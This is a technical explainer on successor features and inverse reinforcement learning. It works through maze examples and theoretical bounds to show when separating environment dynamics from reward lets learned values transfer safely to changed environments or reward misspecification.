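# Does separating environment dynamics from reward make learned values transfer safely?

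## Splitting value into predictions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a game-playing program or a robot learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can over time. To do so, it needs to estimate how good each option is in the long run, which depends on what will happen next and how much reward that brings. The agent can learn this estimate directly as a single number, or it can learn the two parts separately and combine them whenever it has to choose. With the parts separated, a delivery robot that knows its way around a building should not have to relearn the corridors when its parcels go to a different office. It is much less clear whether the separation still helps when the corridors change or when the robot misjudges what a delivery is worth.

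### States, actions and value

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, such as the robot's position. The agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities are the dynamics, or transition law, and they depend only on the current state and action. A reward function r assigns a number to each state or transition. The agent's policy π is its rule, possibly random, for choosing actions. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, so later rewards count for less.

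The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The action value Q(s, a) is the same sum when the agent takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards. Once the agent knows Q for its current policy, it can get a policy at least as good by taking the action with the highest Q in every state. Values also satisfy a recursion called the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the reward there plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

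*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) divides the methods for finding values into two main families. A model-based agent learns P and r and works out values by chaining single steps together. A model-free agent stores the values themselves, without a model. After each step it computes a prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), and moves V(s) slightly in that direction. In this method, called temporal-difference learning, the agent corrects an earlier guess with a slightly later one instead of waiting for the final outcome.

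Model-based methods adapt to changes in the environment more easily than model-free methods, but they need more computation to choose an action. In value iteration, a standard planning method, the number of operations per sweep is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, so a problem with 1,000 states and four actions needs about four million. A model-free agent just looks up its stored values. But if someone blocks a corridor, the planner can change one or two entries in its model and recompute, while the model-free agent has outdated values for every state whose path led through that corridor and must move through the environment again to correct them.

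### The successor representation

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced a third option, the successor representation. It is based on the idea that an agent should treat two states as similar when similar states follow them. The representation, M, is a table that describes each state by how often the agent can expect to visit every other state from there, with later visits discounted.

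Its formula takes two steps. First, fold the policy into the dynamics to get T, the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under the agent's current behaviour:

T(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

The matrix T gives the chances of being in each state after one step, T² after two steps, and so on. Adding up the discounted visits then gives

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, which counts the present state as a visit with no delay. (Multiplying the series by I − γT cancels everything except I, hence the inverse.) If R lists the reward in each state, the values are simply V = MR. Some presentations start counting at the next state instead. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in the review *Predictive representations*, do so and get T(I − γT)⁻¹, which shifts every delay by one step and changes nothing of substance.

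The agent can learn M without knowing T or inverting a matrix. After a step from s to s′, it moves the row M(s, ·) a fraction of the way towards 1ₛ + γM(s′, ·), where 1ₛ has a one in the position for s and zeros elsewhere. This is the temporal-difference rule that the model-free agent uses, applied to a row of predictions instead of a single value. Choosing an action takes little computation, because each value is one weighted sum. The drawback is memory, since 1,000 states need a million entries.

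The successor representation is nearly as fast as a model-free method and has some of the flexibility of a model when rewards change. But as Carvalho and colleagues explain, M compiles the transition matrix in a way that keeps the accumulated effect of the transitions and discards the individual ones. An agent that stores only M can predict how often it will end up in the far office but has no record of which doors it goes through on the way.

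### Successor features

A table over all pairs of states is hopeless when the states are camera images or continuous positions. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, at Google's laboratory DeepMind, replaced states with features. They assume that the expected reward of a transition is a weighted sum,

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

where φ lists the features of the transition and the reward weights w specify how much each one is worth. The successor features ψ are the expected discounted sums of those features under a policy π:

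ψ(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]

Because w is constant, it can be taken outside the expectation, which gives Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w. If the features only indicate which state the agent is in, ψ is the successor representation.

In one of Barreto and colleagues' test environments, an agent moves through four rooms with twelve objects, each either present or already collected, so there are 4,096 object configurations on top of a continuous position. The objects fall into three classes, and the reward depends only on the class of object picked up and on reaching the goal, so only four features and four weights are needed to cover every task in the family. Barreto and colleagues also remark that the linear form excludes no reward function, since one of the features could be the reward itself. That is correct, but such a feature would be of little use for a different reward. In practice, the features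 need to span the rewards that the agent will meet later.

The weights w can be learned by ordinary regression, minimising the squared error between φ · w and the observed rewards. *Noise Resilience of Successor and Predecessor Feature Algorithms* gives the incremental version, in which the agent adds α(r − φ · w)φ to w after each step, where α is a small learning rate. Unlike the weights, the successor features require predicting the future, so they are learned by temporal-difference learning, which moves ψ(s, a) towards φ + γψ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the policy takes in s′.

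Some methods don't fully separate the two parts. Russek and colleagues train their weights on the prediction error for long-run value, so the values can be accurate even while M is still inaccurate. The weights then absorb some of the error in M and may not equal the rewards. Rewards can also affect what the predictions learn. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, fit w to the observed rewards but train ψ by comparing the product ψ · w with a target value. This loss constrains only the product, so many different ψ would satisfy it equally well. Having separate components labelled "predictions" and "rewards" therefore doesn't guarantee that each component learns what its label describes.

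### A maze with two corridors

A small maze shows what the split achieves when everything in it is exact. From the start, going left leads to room A and then to room X, which holds a reward of 10. Going right leads to room B and then to room Y, which holds a reward of 1. The episode ends in X or Y, and γ is 0.9. With one feature per room, and with the start counted as a visit at no delay, the agent's successor features at the start are these:

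| First action | Start | A | B | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |

The reward weights are 10 for X, 1 for Y and zero elsewhere. Left is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and right is worth 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, so the agent goes left. (If the reward came on the transition into X, as in the notation of Barreto and colleagues, it would arrive one step sooner and left would be worth 9.)

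If the rewards are then swapped, and the agent learns this by being placed in X and Y rather than walking there from the start, regression changes two weights. The same stored table now gives 0.81 for left and 8.1 for right, so the agent goes right on its next trip. A purely model-free agent would still go left, because its stored value for left is 8.1 and nothing has happened at the start to correct it.

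If the rewards are restored and the paths are swapped instead, so that A leads to Y and B leads to X, the agent can again learn the change locally, by being placed several times in A, then in B, and seeing where it ends up. The predictions stored for A and B adjust, but those for the start do not, because the update rule changes only the row of the state the agent has just left. The table still has 0.81 under X for going left, so the agent still values left at 8.1. Left is now worth only 0.81, and the agent goes left even though right is better. A planner with the same experience would have changed two entries in P, recomputed, and gone right.

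More experience does not necessarily fix the problem, either. Each time the agent goes left, its stored predictions for left move closer to the truth, and the value of left falls from 8.1 towards 0.81. It never falls below 0.81, which is still the agent's estimate for right. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value will therefore go left forever, and it will discover that right is worth 8.1 only if it occasionally explores by going right.

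Russek and colleagues simulated both situations in larger grid mazes based on psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. Their agent first wandered at random and learned M. In one test, it then found a reward by repeatedly starting on the rewarded square, and on the first trial from the usual start its values already gave the shortest route. In the other test, a barrier closed the known route, and the agent encountered it only from the adjacent square. When the agent returned to the start, it still headed for the barrier. They found no parameter settings that let this version of the algorithm pass the second test, so the failure comes from what the agent stores, not from slow learning. The first kind of test, where rewards change, is called reward revaluation, and the second, where paths change, is called transition revaluation. Experimenters have run both kinds with people.

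### The policy inside the predictions

The two-corridor maze is an easy case for successor features because the agent makes only one choice, at the start. A harder version adds a door from A to a third room, Z, which is empty during training, while X is worth 1 and Y is worth 10. The agent learns to go right at the start, and to continue to X whenever it is in A. Then a reward of 20 is placed in Z. In A, the agent immediately prefers the door to Z. At the start, however, its prediction for left is still based on continuing from A to X. It values left at 0.81 and right at 8.1, so it goes right, although the best plan, going left and then through the door, is worth 0.81 × 20 = 16.2.

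The dynamics stayed fixed and the agent knew every reward, but the policy on which ψ was based went out of date. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* analyses a choice problem with the same structure. The successor representation evaluates the first choice as if the agent would still make its old choices later, so the agent chooses wrongly until it relearns or recomputes the representation.

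Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) encountered this problem in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent kept a single ψ while the goal in a 10-by-10 grid moved around the four corners. When the agent returned to fully random exploration each time the goal moved, then gradually explored less, it averaged 34.5 steps per episode, against 99.5 for an otherwise identical learner that stored action values directly. When it explored at a constant rate of 30 per cent, it learned the first goal but then hit the 200-step limit on the others until a goal like the first returned. The researchers conclude that an old ψ can only serve as a starting point in the search for a new optimal policy. Barreto and colleagues partly address this with generalized policy improvement, which stores successor features for several policies, evaluates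 all of them on the new reward, and in each state takes the action with the highest estimated value under any of them. How well this works depends on which policies the agent has stored.

Successor features separate out only the reward. Barreto and colleagues write that these features "summarize the dynamics induced by π", meaning the dynamics and the policy together.

### What can change, and what an agent can keep

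Three things can therefore change between training and use. The reward can change, as when a hungry animal becomes thirsty and starts to prefer water to food. The dynamics can change, as when a floor gets slippery or a robot carries a heavier load. The policy can also change, usually because the reward or the dynamics did. If only the reward changes, ψ stays exactly correct for a given policy, but that policy is now out of date. New dynamics generally make ψ wrong even for the old policy because, as *Uncertainty-aware transfer across tasks using hybrid model-based successor feature reinforcement learning* (2023) points out, any change in P alters T and therefore the whole construction of M.

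Barreto and colleagues mention as a possible benefit that an agent need only relearn "the relevant module" when either the reward or the dynamics changes. This saves a lot of relearning when the reward changes, because the module is then a short list of weights, but little when the dynamics change. If fifty squares of corridor lead to room A, changing where A leads alters one entry of P and the predictions of all fifty squares. Chua and colleagues, who study environments whose dynamics drift continuously, add that when an agent learns its features φ from experience, φ must adapt along with ψ, while w has no role in tracking the drift.

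One way to reuse what an agent has learned is to keep ψ and change w, which assumes that the environment will behave as before. The other is to keep the reward and replan under the new dynamics, which assumes that the reward is right. Much of inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour in the hope of reusing it this way. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods for transfer across rewards typically assume shared dynamics, while robust reinforcement learning, which prepares an agent for a range of possible dynamics, typically assumes a fixed reward.

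Safe transfer to a new environment has two requirements. First, the agent's policy must stay near-optimal for the true reward r under the new dynamics P′, meaning that the gap between the best achievable value and the policy's value is small from every state the agent may start in. Second, if the gap is large, someone or something must be able to detect it before the policy causes harm.

The second requirement matters because some failures are harder to detect than others. After the path swap in the two-corridor maze, the agent's stored predictions contradict each other. In its row for A, the agent goes on to Y, but in its row for "left", it still reaches X. An agent that also remembers that left leads to A could find this conflict by comparing the two rows, without taking a step. An error in the reward may produce no such conflict. An observer who watches an expert go left in the original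 maze might conclude that the expert values room A itself at 9 and room B at 0.9, and cares nothing for X and Y. This misspecified reward gives left 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and right 0.81, as the true one does. If the paths are then swapped and the agent plans with the inferred reward and a perfect map of the new maze, it goes left, again expecting 8.1, and passes through A into Y as predicted. The trip is worth only 0.81 under the true reward, but if the agent receives no true rewards after training, everything it observes along the way matches its expectations.

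## What theory guarantees for successor features

An agent with successor features can quickly work out what an old policy would earn under a new reward. This is little help if the old policy does poorly under that reward, as it did when a reward of 20 appeared in room Z. With generalized policy improvement, the agent therefore compares several stored policies and takes, in each state, the action with the highest estimated value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues proved two theorems about how well this works for tasks that share dynamics. Later work shows how much the guarantee weakens when the dynamics differ too.

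### Choosing among stored policies

Suppose the agent has stored policies π₁, …, πₙ, along with the successor features ψ₁, …, ψₙ of each. When the reward weights change to w, it computes Qᵢ(s, a) = ψᵢ(s, a) · w for every stored policy and takes the action

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

Because the agent chooses again in every state, it may act like one policy for a few steps and then like another.

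If the stored values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored one, from every state. To see why, let Q_max(s, a) be the highest of the stored values. If the agent takes action a in state s, then stops and receives a final reward equal to Q_max for the best action in the state it reaches, that reward is at least what any stored policy would have earned from there. The total is therefore at least Qᵢ(s, a) for every i, and so at least Q_max(s, a). If the agent follows the new policy for more steps before stopping, each extra step leaves the total the same or raises it. Discounting shrinks the final reward towards zero as the number of steps grows, so the total approaches the new policy's true value, which must then be at least Q_max.

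In the maze with the door to Z, the agent's choice of direction depends on which policies it has stored. Suppose Z held the reward in some earlier task, so the agent has a second policy that goes left and then through the door. For going left, this policy's successor features have an entry of 0.81 for Z, so the agent values left at 0.81 × 20 = 16.2 and goes left. If the second policy instead goes left and continues to X, no stored policy uses the door, and the agent still goes right for 8.1. The theorem holds in both cases because it only guarantees that the agent does at least as well as its best stored policy. In the second case, that policy earns 8.1, half of the 16.2 available.

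The new policy can also outperform every stored one. If one policy is best in the east wing of a building and another in the west wing, a robot that crosses both wings can use each where it is better. This doesn't strictly require successor features, but they reduce the evaluation of old policies on the new reward to one weighted sum per policy and action. Without them, the agent would have to evaluate each old policy from scratch, and as Barreto and colleagues point out, it might as well spend that effort learning a new policy.

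Errors in the stored values weaken the guarantee. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the new policy can do worse than the best stored policy by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε when γ is 0.9. Taking the maximum tends to select overestimates, and the agent can repeat that mistake at every step.

### A bound on the loss

Doing as well as an old policy is not the same as doing well. The second theorem compares the agent with the best possible policy for the new task. If the stored policies are optimal for tasks with reward weights w₁, …, wₙ, then

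loss ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) × (φ_max · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

Here ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance between the new weights and those of stored task j, and the minimum selects the nearest stored task. φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector. Their product limits how much the reward for a single step can differ between the two tasks, and dividing by 1 − γ adds this up over all future steps. The factor of 2 appears because the best policy for the new task may earn more than the old policy did in its own task, and the old policy may also earn less in the new task than it used to. The last term, ε, is again the largest error in any estimated value, whether it comes from ψ or from w.

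With γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1 and exact estimates, a reward mismatch of 0.05 reduces the value by at most 20 × 0.05 = 1. If the weights have length 1, values lie between −10 and 10, so the loss is at most a twentieth of the range.

The bound is still demanding if the agent has to be ready for any reward. In Barreto and colleagues' four-room environment, γ is 0.95 and each task draws the rewards for the three object classes at random between −1 and 1. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 on every such task, the agent would need a stored task within 0.025 of each possible set of weights. Comparing volumes shows that this takes more than 120,000 stored policies. The agents in the experiment met only 250 tasks, but successor features with generalized policy improvement still earned more than twice as much reward per task as another method that reuses old policies. That method in turn earned about twice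 as much as ordinary Q-learning, which is model-free. In a second experiment, a simulated robotic arm trained on four target positions also got better at reaching eight others. The method therefore works much better than the bound alone suggests, at least when the dynamics stay fixed.

A well-chosen library needs far fewer policies than an evenly spaced one. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) considers libraries in which some stored policy comes within ε₁ of the best achievable value for every set of weights. Generalized policy improvement then loses at most ε₁, however far the new weights are from the stored ones.

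Distance between weights is also a crude measure of whether a reward error matters. The observer in the two-corridor maze inferred a reward of 9 for room A and 0.9 for room B, when the true rewards were 10 for X and 1 for Y. The two sets of weights are 13.5 apart, so the bound on the loss is 270. In the original maze the actual loss is zero, because both rewards favour going left. After the path swap, the loss is 7.29. The weights are equally far apart in both mazes, so the bound is the same whether the error is harmless or harmful.

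### One transition law for all tasks

The second theorem assumes that all tasks share one transition law, P. To compare two tasks, Barreto and colleagues subtract one Bellman equation from the other. With the same P in both, this leaves the difference in reward and γ times the difference in the value of the next state, and the bound follows from these two terms. A difference in P would add a third term, the change in the next-state probabilities multiplied by the value of those states. Values can be 1/(1 − γ) times as large as rewards, so a small change in P can cause as much error as a much larger change in reward.

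The first theorem requires values that are accurate in the current environment, though it doesn't require a shared history. After the path swap, the stored value of going left is 8.1 and the true value is 0.81, so ε is 7.29. The guarantee therefore weakens by about 146, although no trip in the maze is worth more than 8.1.

Most later extensions still assume that tasks differ only in their rewards. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) extends the bound to rewards that the features cannot express exactly, but still within one environment. In *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), tasks also differ only in their rewards.

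The assumption can fail even when the physical environment stays the same. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (Zhao and Li, 2026) studies teams in which each agent applies generalized policy improvement to its own library. An agent's stored successor features describe what happened while its teammates followed their old policies, so when the teammates also switch policies, the agent in effect faces new dynamics. Zhao and Li prove that the team can then do worse than under every joint policy in the library, even if each agent's reward depends only on its own action. They also show that a team is safe if all its members switch together to one stored joint policy, because every agent's predictions then remain valid. However, a team restricted in this way cannot give different agents new goals of their own.

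### Splitting the dynamics as well

Nikulski and colleagues try to remove the assumption by treating the dynamics the way Barreto and colleagues treat the reward. They write the transition probabilities as a weighted sum of known transition features η:

P(s′ | s, a) = η(s, a, s′) · p

For example, one feature could give the probabilities of each next position on a dry floor and another the probabilities on ice. The weights p, which are non-negative and add up to 1, would then represent how icy the floor is. An agent that moves to a new floor would only need a new p.

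The agent learns a table τ for each state and action, with one row per transition feature and one column per reward feature. It estimates values as

Q(s, a) = pᵀ τ(s, a) w

where pᵀ means that p multiplies the table from the left. Each τ belongs to a reference task with its own reward weights z, dynamics weights q and optimal policy. A row of τ contains the discounted reward features that the agent can expect if the next transition follows one particular transition feature and all later transitions follow the old dynamics q. Multiplying by p therefore corrects only the first step. Written out, the estimate is the expected reward of this step under p, plus γ times the value of the next state, which the agent reaches under p but values as if q applied from then on.

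In the path swap, suppose one transition feature describes the original maze and another describes the swapped one. The agent learns τ in the original maze and, after the swap, is given the correct new p. Its estimate in room A is right, because the only step that matters there is the next one, to Y. But at the start, going left leads to A in both mazes, so correcting the first step changes nothing. The agent still values A as if it led to X, estimates 8.1 for left, and wrongly goes left, as it did with ordinary successor features.

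Storing a second task, learned in the swapped maze, only partly helps. The second task correctly gives 8.1 for moving right, but the first still gives 8.1 for moving left. The agent takes the maximum over both, so the accurate estimate ties with the outdated one.

Theorem 1 of *Robust Successor Features* bounds the loss from all these sources:

loss ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) × [φ_max · min(‖w − z‖ + κ‖z‖/(1 − γ)) + (γ φ_max ‖w‖/(1 − γ)²) · max κ + ‖w‖ρ]

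The minimum and maximum run over the stored tasks. κ limits the total absolute difference in next-state probabilities between the new task and a stored one, and lies between 0 and 2. The first part of the bound is small if at least one stored task resembles the new one in both reward and dynamics. The middle part comes from correcting only the first step. It depends on the stored task whose dynamics are furthest from the new task's, because the estimate the agent uses may come from any stored task. An agent that knows p could reduce this part by leaving out tasks with very different dynamics. ρ is the error in the learned τ. If all tasks share dynamics, κ is zero and the bound reduces to the earlier one.

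To see how large these terms are, take γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1, weights w and z of length 1, and no error in τ. A reward mismatch of 0.05 alone still costs at most 1. With identical rewards and κ = 0.05 for every stored task, the bound is

20 × (0.05/0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05/0.01) = 20 × (0.5 + 4.5) = 100

But values lie between −10 and 10, so no policy can lose more than 20, and the guarantee is informative only if κ is below 0.01. For a robot that either moves as intended or slips sideways, the chance of moving as intended must then change by less than half a percentage point, for example from 80 to 79.6 per cent.

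This is a worst case. The proof allows for errors that all point in the same direction, and for an agent that picks the most misleading estimate at every step. Comparing it with a bound for a single policy shows how much of the 100 comes from these allowances. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) bounds the error from evaluating a policy in a slightly wrong model and proves that no smaller bound is possible in general. In its worst case, the true model has two states that the agent never leaves, one with a reward of 1 per step and one with no reward. In the wrong model, the agent moves from the first state to the second with a probability of 2.5 per cent per step (κ = 0.05). With γ = 0.9, this lowers the value of the first state from 10 to about 8.2.

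The loss from choosing a policy in the wrong model is at most twice the evaluation error, or about 7.3 out of a possible 20 if rewards depend only on the current state and action and range from −1 to 1. The same limit applies to an agent that keeps following its old optimal policy after the dynamics shift by this amount, provided the reward stays the same. Keeping the old policy therefore has a better guarantee than generalized policy improvement with a partly corrected τ, because choosing among inaccurate estimates at every step adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ). With longer horizons, even Lobel and Parr's bound stops being useful. At γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, it allows an evaluation error of 71 out of 100, so the limit on the loss, which is twice that, exceeds the whole range.

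Nikulski and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no earlier method using successor features and generalized policy improvement guaranteed a bound on the loss when both reward and dynamics change. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) had already bounded the error in the estimated values, a related quantity, for an agent that updates its successor features with observations from the new environment.

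### A test on a small grid

Nikulski and colleagues tested their method on a 3-by-4 grid with one blocked cell and two cells that end the episode, one with a reward of +1 and the other with a reward of −1. Each action moves the agent in the intended direction with some probability and otherwise sideways, and each step gives a small negative reward. The agent should take the shortest route to the +1 cell, even past the −1 cell, unless it slips sideways so often that a longer, safer route is better.

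They compared the full method with universal successor features approximators, an earlier method that uses a single neural network for many policies but doesn't represent the dynamics. They also trained two reduced versions of their own method, one with only the rewards varying and the other with only the dynamics varying. They evaluated all four on 620 combinations of the probability of moving as intended (0.65 to 0.95) and the step cost (0.01 to 0.20). The full method had trained on only four of these combinations. Policy accuracy is the share of states in which the agent picks the optimal action, and value error is the average absolute error in Q.

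| Method | Probability of intended move in training | Step cost in training | Policy accuracy | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | 0.65, 0.95 | 0.02, 0.2 | 93.6% | 0.063 |
| Universal successor features approximators | 0.65, 0.95 | 0.02, 0.2 | 86.7% | 0.131 |
| Reduced version, only rewards vary | 0.8 | 0.02, 0.2 | 86.8% | 0.186 |
| Reduced version, only dynamics vary | 0.65, 0.95 | 0.1 | 91.3% | 0.263 |

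The comparison with the universal approximators is the most informative because both methods trained on the same four settings. The universal approximators were most accurate when the probability of moving as intended was just under 0.8, close to the average of their training settings. Without a representation of the dynamics, they seem to have learned a compromise between those settings. The reduced versions trained on only two settings each, so their lower scores may partly reflect less varied training.

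The two measures rank the methods differently. The version exposed only to changes in the dynamics had the worst value error but the second-best accuracy. An agent can misjudge the value of every action and still rank the actions correctly. The ranking of actions matters more for transfer, but accuracy doesn't measure how much reward the remaining mistakes lose, and a single wrong move next to the −1 cell could lose a lot. The grid also has only nine cells where the agent has a choice, so the gap between 93.6 and 86.7 per cent is about 0.6 of a cell per setting.

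These results are far better than the theorem guarantees. When the probability of moving as intended goes from 0.65 to 0.8, κ is at least 0.3, thirty times the level at which the bound stops being informative in the example above. One reason may be that the network takes q as an input, so an agent can set q = p and get predictions for the new dynamics directly. All the mismatch terms are then zero, and the loss depends only on ρ, which measures how well the network generalizes to dynamics it has not seen. The theorem does not bound ρ, so only experiments can show how large it is.

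In the main test, Nikulski and colleagues gave the agent the true reward weights and the true dynamics weights. This measures how well the agent can use a correct description of a new task, but not whether it would notice that the description was wrong. In a smaller test, the agents had to estimate both sets of weights from experience in unseen environments. Over the first 50 steps, robust successor features adapted in all the environments and the universal approximators in only some. An agent that learned from scratch barely improved. The researchers still supplied the features, and left learning them to future work.

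### Which features can carry over

Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, examine what features must preserve for an agent to reuse them. They first show that, within a single task, learning successor features can be the same as model-free learning. They compare two agents that have the same experience and use the same features, which predict the reward exactly. One agent learns values directly as a weighted sum of the features, while the other learns successor features as weighted sums of those features and multiplies them by the reward weights w. If both agents start with the same value estimates, their estimates remain the same after every step.

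The proof follows from the two agents' updates. The second agent adjusts ψ(s, a) in proportion to φ + γψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a). Multiplying this by w gives r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), the prediction error from which the first agent learns. The split therefore doesn't speed up learning on the original task, though it helps later, when w changes. If the first agent fails to converge, the second does too.

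Lehnert and Littman show that complete and exact tables of successor representations for all actions together determine every one-step transition probability, and that inverting a matrix recovers these probabilities. But an agent that only looks up ψ and multiplies it by w never performs this inversion, and it generally can't if it has compressed many states into a few features that suit one policy.

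Such compression can make it impossible to find a better policy. In one of their examples, two states A and B have equal values for an agent that acts at random, so a representation built to predict those values can treat them as one state. But the best action differs between them. After action b, an agent that started in A can collect 0.5 per step, and one that started in B can collect 1. Once the representation merges the two states, no choice of reward weights lets the agent act differently in them.

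The linear successor feature model requires a state's features to predict the immediate reward and the successor features for each action. In the simplest case, the features assign each state to one of n groups. If the predictions are exact, any two states in the same group have the same expected reward for every action and the same probability of moving to each group. A representation that allows exact predictions for one policy that treats all states in a group alike also allows them for every other such policy, so it remains valid when the policy changes. When the predictions are approximate, the errors in the values grow in proportion to the one-step errors.

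The grouping of states then carries over to a new task, while the agent learns the new transitions and rewards from new data. Lehnert and Littman tested this on two 10-by-10 grids with different barriers and goals. Their model learned on the first grid to group neighbouring cells. With this grouping, an agent needed less data to find a near-optimal route on the second grid than a planner that learned about every cell separately. Another representation grouped cells by their value on the first grid, so it merged cells in different corners that were about equally far from a goal. Agents that used it almost always failed to reach the goal on the second grid within 5,000 steps.

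A second experiment shows where this kind of transfer fails. An agent operates a combination lock with three dials of five digits each, which gives 125 states. During training, the right dial is broken and spins at random, and the reward depends only on the other two. The model learns to ignore the right dial, which leaves 25 groups of states. In the first test, the winning combination is different and the left dial turns the other way, so both the reward and the dynamics have changed. The right dial is still irrelevant, and the agent learns almost as fast as with a grouping designed by hand.

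In the second test, the middle dial spins at random and the right dial affects the reward. The agent now learns more slowly than it would without grouping. It can't distinguish the right dial's positions, so the same apparent state seems to give a reward at random.

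## What behaviour in one environment reveals about a reward

The agents in the last section either observed their rewards or started with the correct reward weights. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner has neither and must infer the reward from an expert's actions. This is difficult because many rewards explain the same actions. Someone who always cycles to work might enjoy the exercise or want to save the bus fare, and these motives lead to different choices once the bus is free.

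Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If two rewards rank all policies in the same order in every environment, it doesn't matter which one the learner picks. The ambiguity is harmful when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the training environment but have different best policies in another.

### Models of the expert

To infer rewards from actions, the learner needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the expert's reward determines its policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses the three most common models.

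In the simplest model, the expert takes only actions with the highest value. The learner then finds out which actions are best but not by how much. An expert who chooses an action worth 1 over an action worth 0 looks the same as one who chooses 100 over 0.

A Boltzmann-rational expert makes mistakes, but makes costly mistakes less often:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ(s, a′))

Here Q is the optimal action value and β controls how reliably the expert picks the better action. If two actions have values of 1 and 0, the expert takes the better one 73 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 95 per cent when β is 3.

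The third model, maximum causal entropy, describes an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. Its formula for the choice probabilities is similar, but the action values account for the expert's own future randomness. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route with connections that is slightly faster if nothing goes wrong. A Boltzmann-rational traveller evaluates the connecting route as if all their later choices would be correct. A traveller who maximises causal entropy allows for later mistakes, and so is more likely to take the direct train.

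An expert who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than a perfect one. In the Boltzmann model, the logarithm of π(a | s)/π(b | s) equals β times the difference between the two action values, so the learner can work out how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good the state itself is. With 1,000 states and four actions, a reward that depends only on the state and action has 4,000 unknown values. The expert's choices give only 3,000 independent probabilities, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the learner is one number short in each state. If the reward can also depend on the next state, there are four million unknowns and still only 3,000 independent probabilities, however long the learner watches.

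### Averaging over outcomes

Suppose a walker can take an icy route, which pays 10 for a safe crossing and −100 for a fall, or a dry route, which always pays 2. If 5 per cent of crossings end in a fall, the icy route is worth

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5

on average, so the walker usually takes it. A learner who watches the walker might conclude that taking the icy route pays 4.5, and store that figure as the reward for the action. This is correct as long as the fall rate stays at 5 per cent. If the weather gets colder and the fall rate rises to 30 per cent, the icy route is really worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) = −23. The learner still values it at 4.5 and takes it, even if it knows the new fall rate exactly.

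The learner could also have settled on a stranger reward of 0 for crossing safely and 90 for falling, which averages the same 4.5 at the old fall rate. At the new rate, it averages 27, so a learner with this reward would favour crossing more strongly as the ice got more dangerous.

Skalse and Abate call this kind of change S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the random next state. Two rewards r₁ and r₂ differ by S′-redistribution under the dynamics P if they have the same average for every state and action:

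Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) r₁(s, a, s′) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) r₂(s, a, s′)

Every policy then has the same expected value under both rewards, so none of the three models can distinguish them. If an outcome never happens under P, its reward can be anything. For example, an expert's behaviour in an environment where nobody can fall reveals nothing about how bad a fall would be.

Skalse and Abate also describe a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that tries to move right lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these outcomes, while another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so both favour trying to move right on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where the agent always moves as intended, the first gives 1 for moving right and the second gives −1.

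### Potential shaping

The second ambiguity moves reward between earlier and later steps. Give each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is the potential of a state and γ is the discount factor. When the discounted rewards along a path are added up, the γΦ(s′) from one step cancels the discounted −Φ(s′) from the next, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount and leaves the differences between actions unchanged. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999 as a way to modify rewards without changing the best policy.

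In this form, potential shaping is harmless under any dynamics, because the cancellation works along every path. Shaping becomes a problem when a learner stores the shaped reward for each state and action without recording the next state it depended on.

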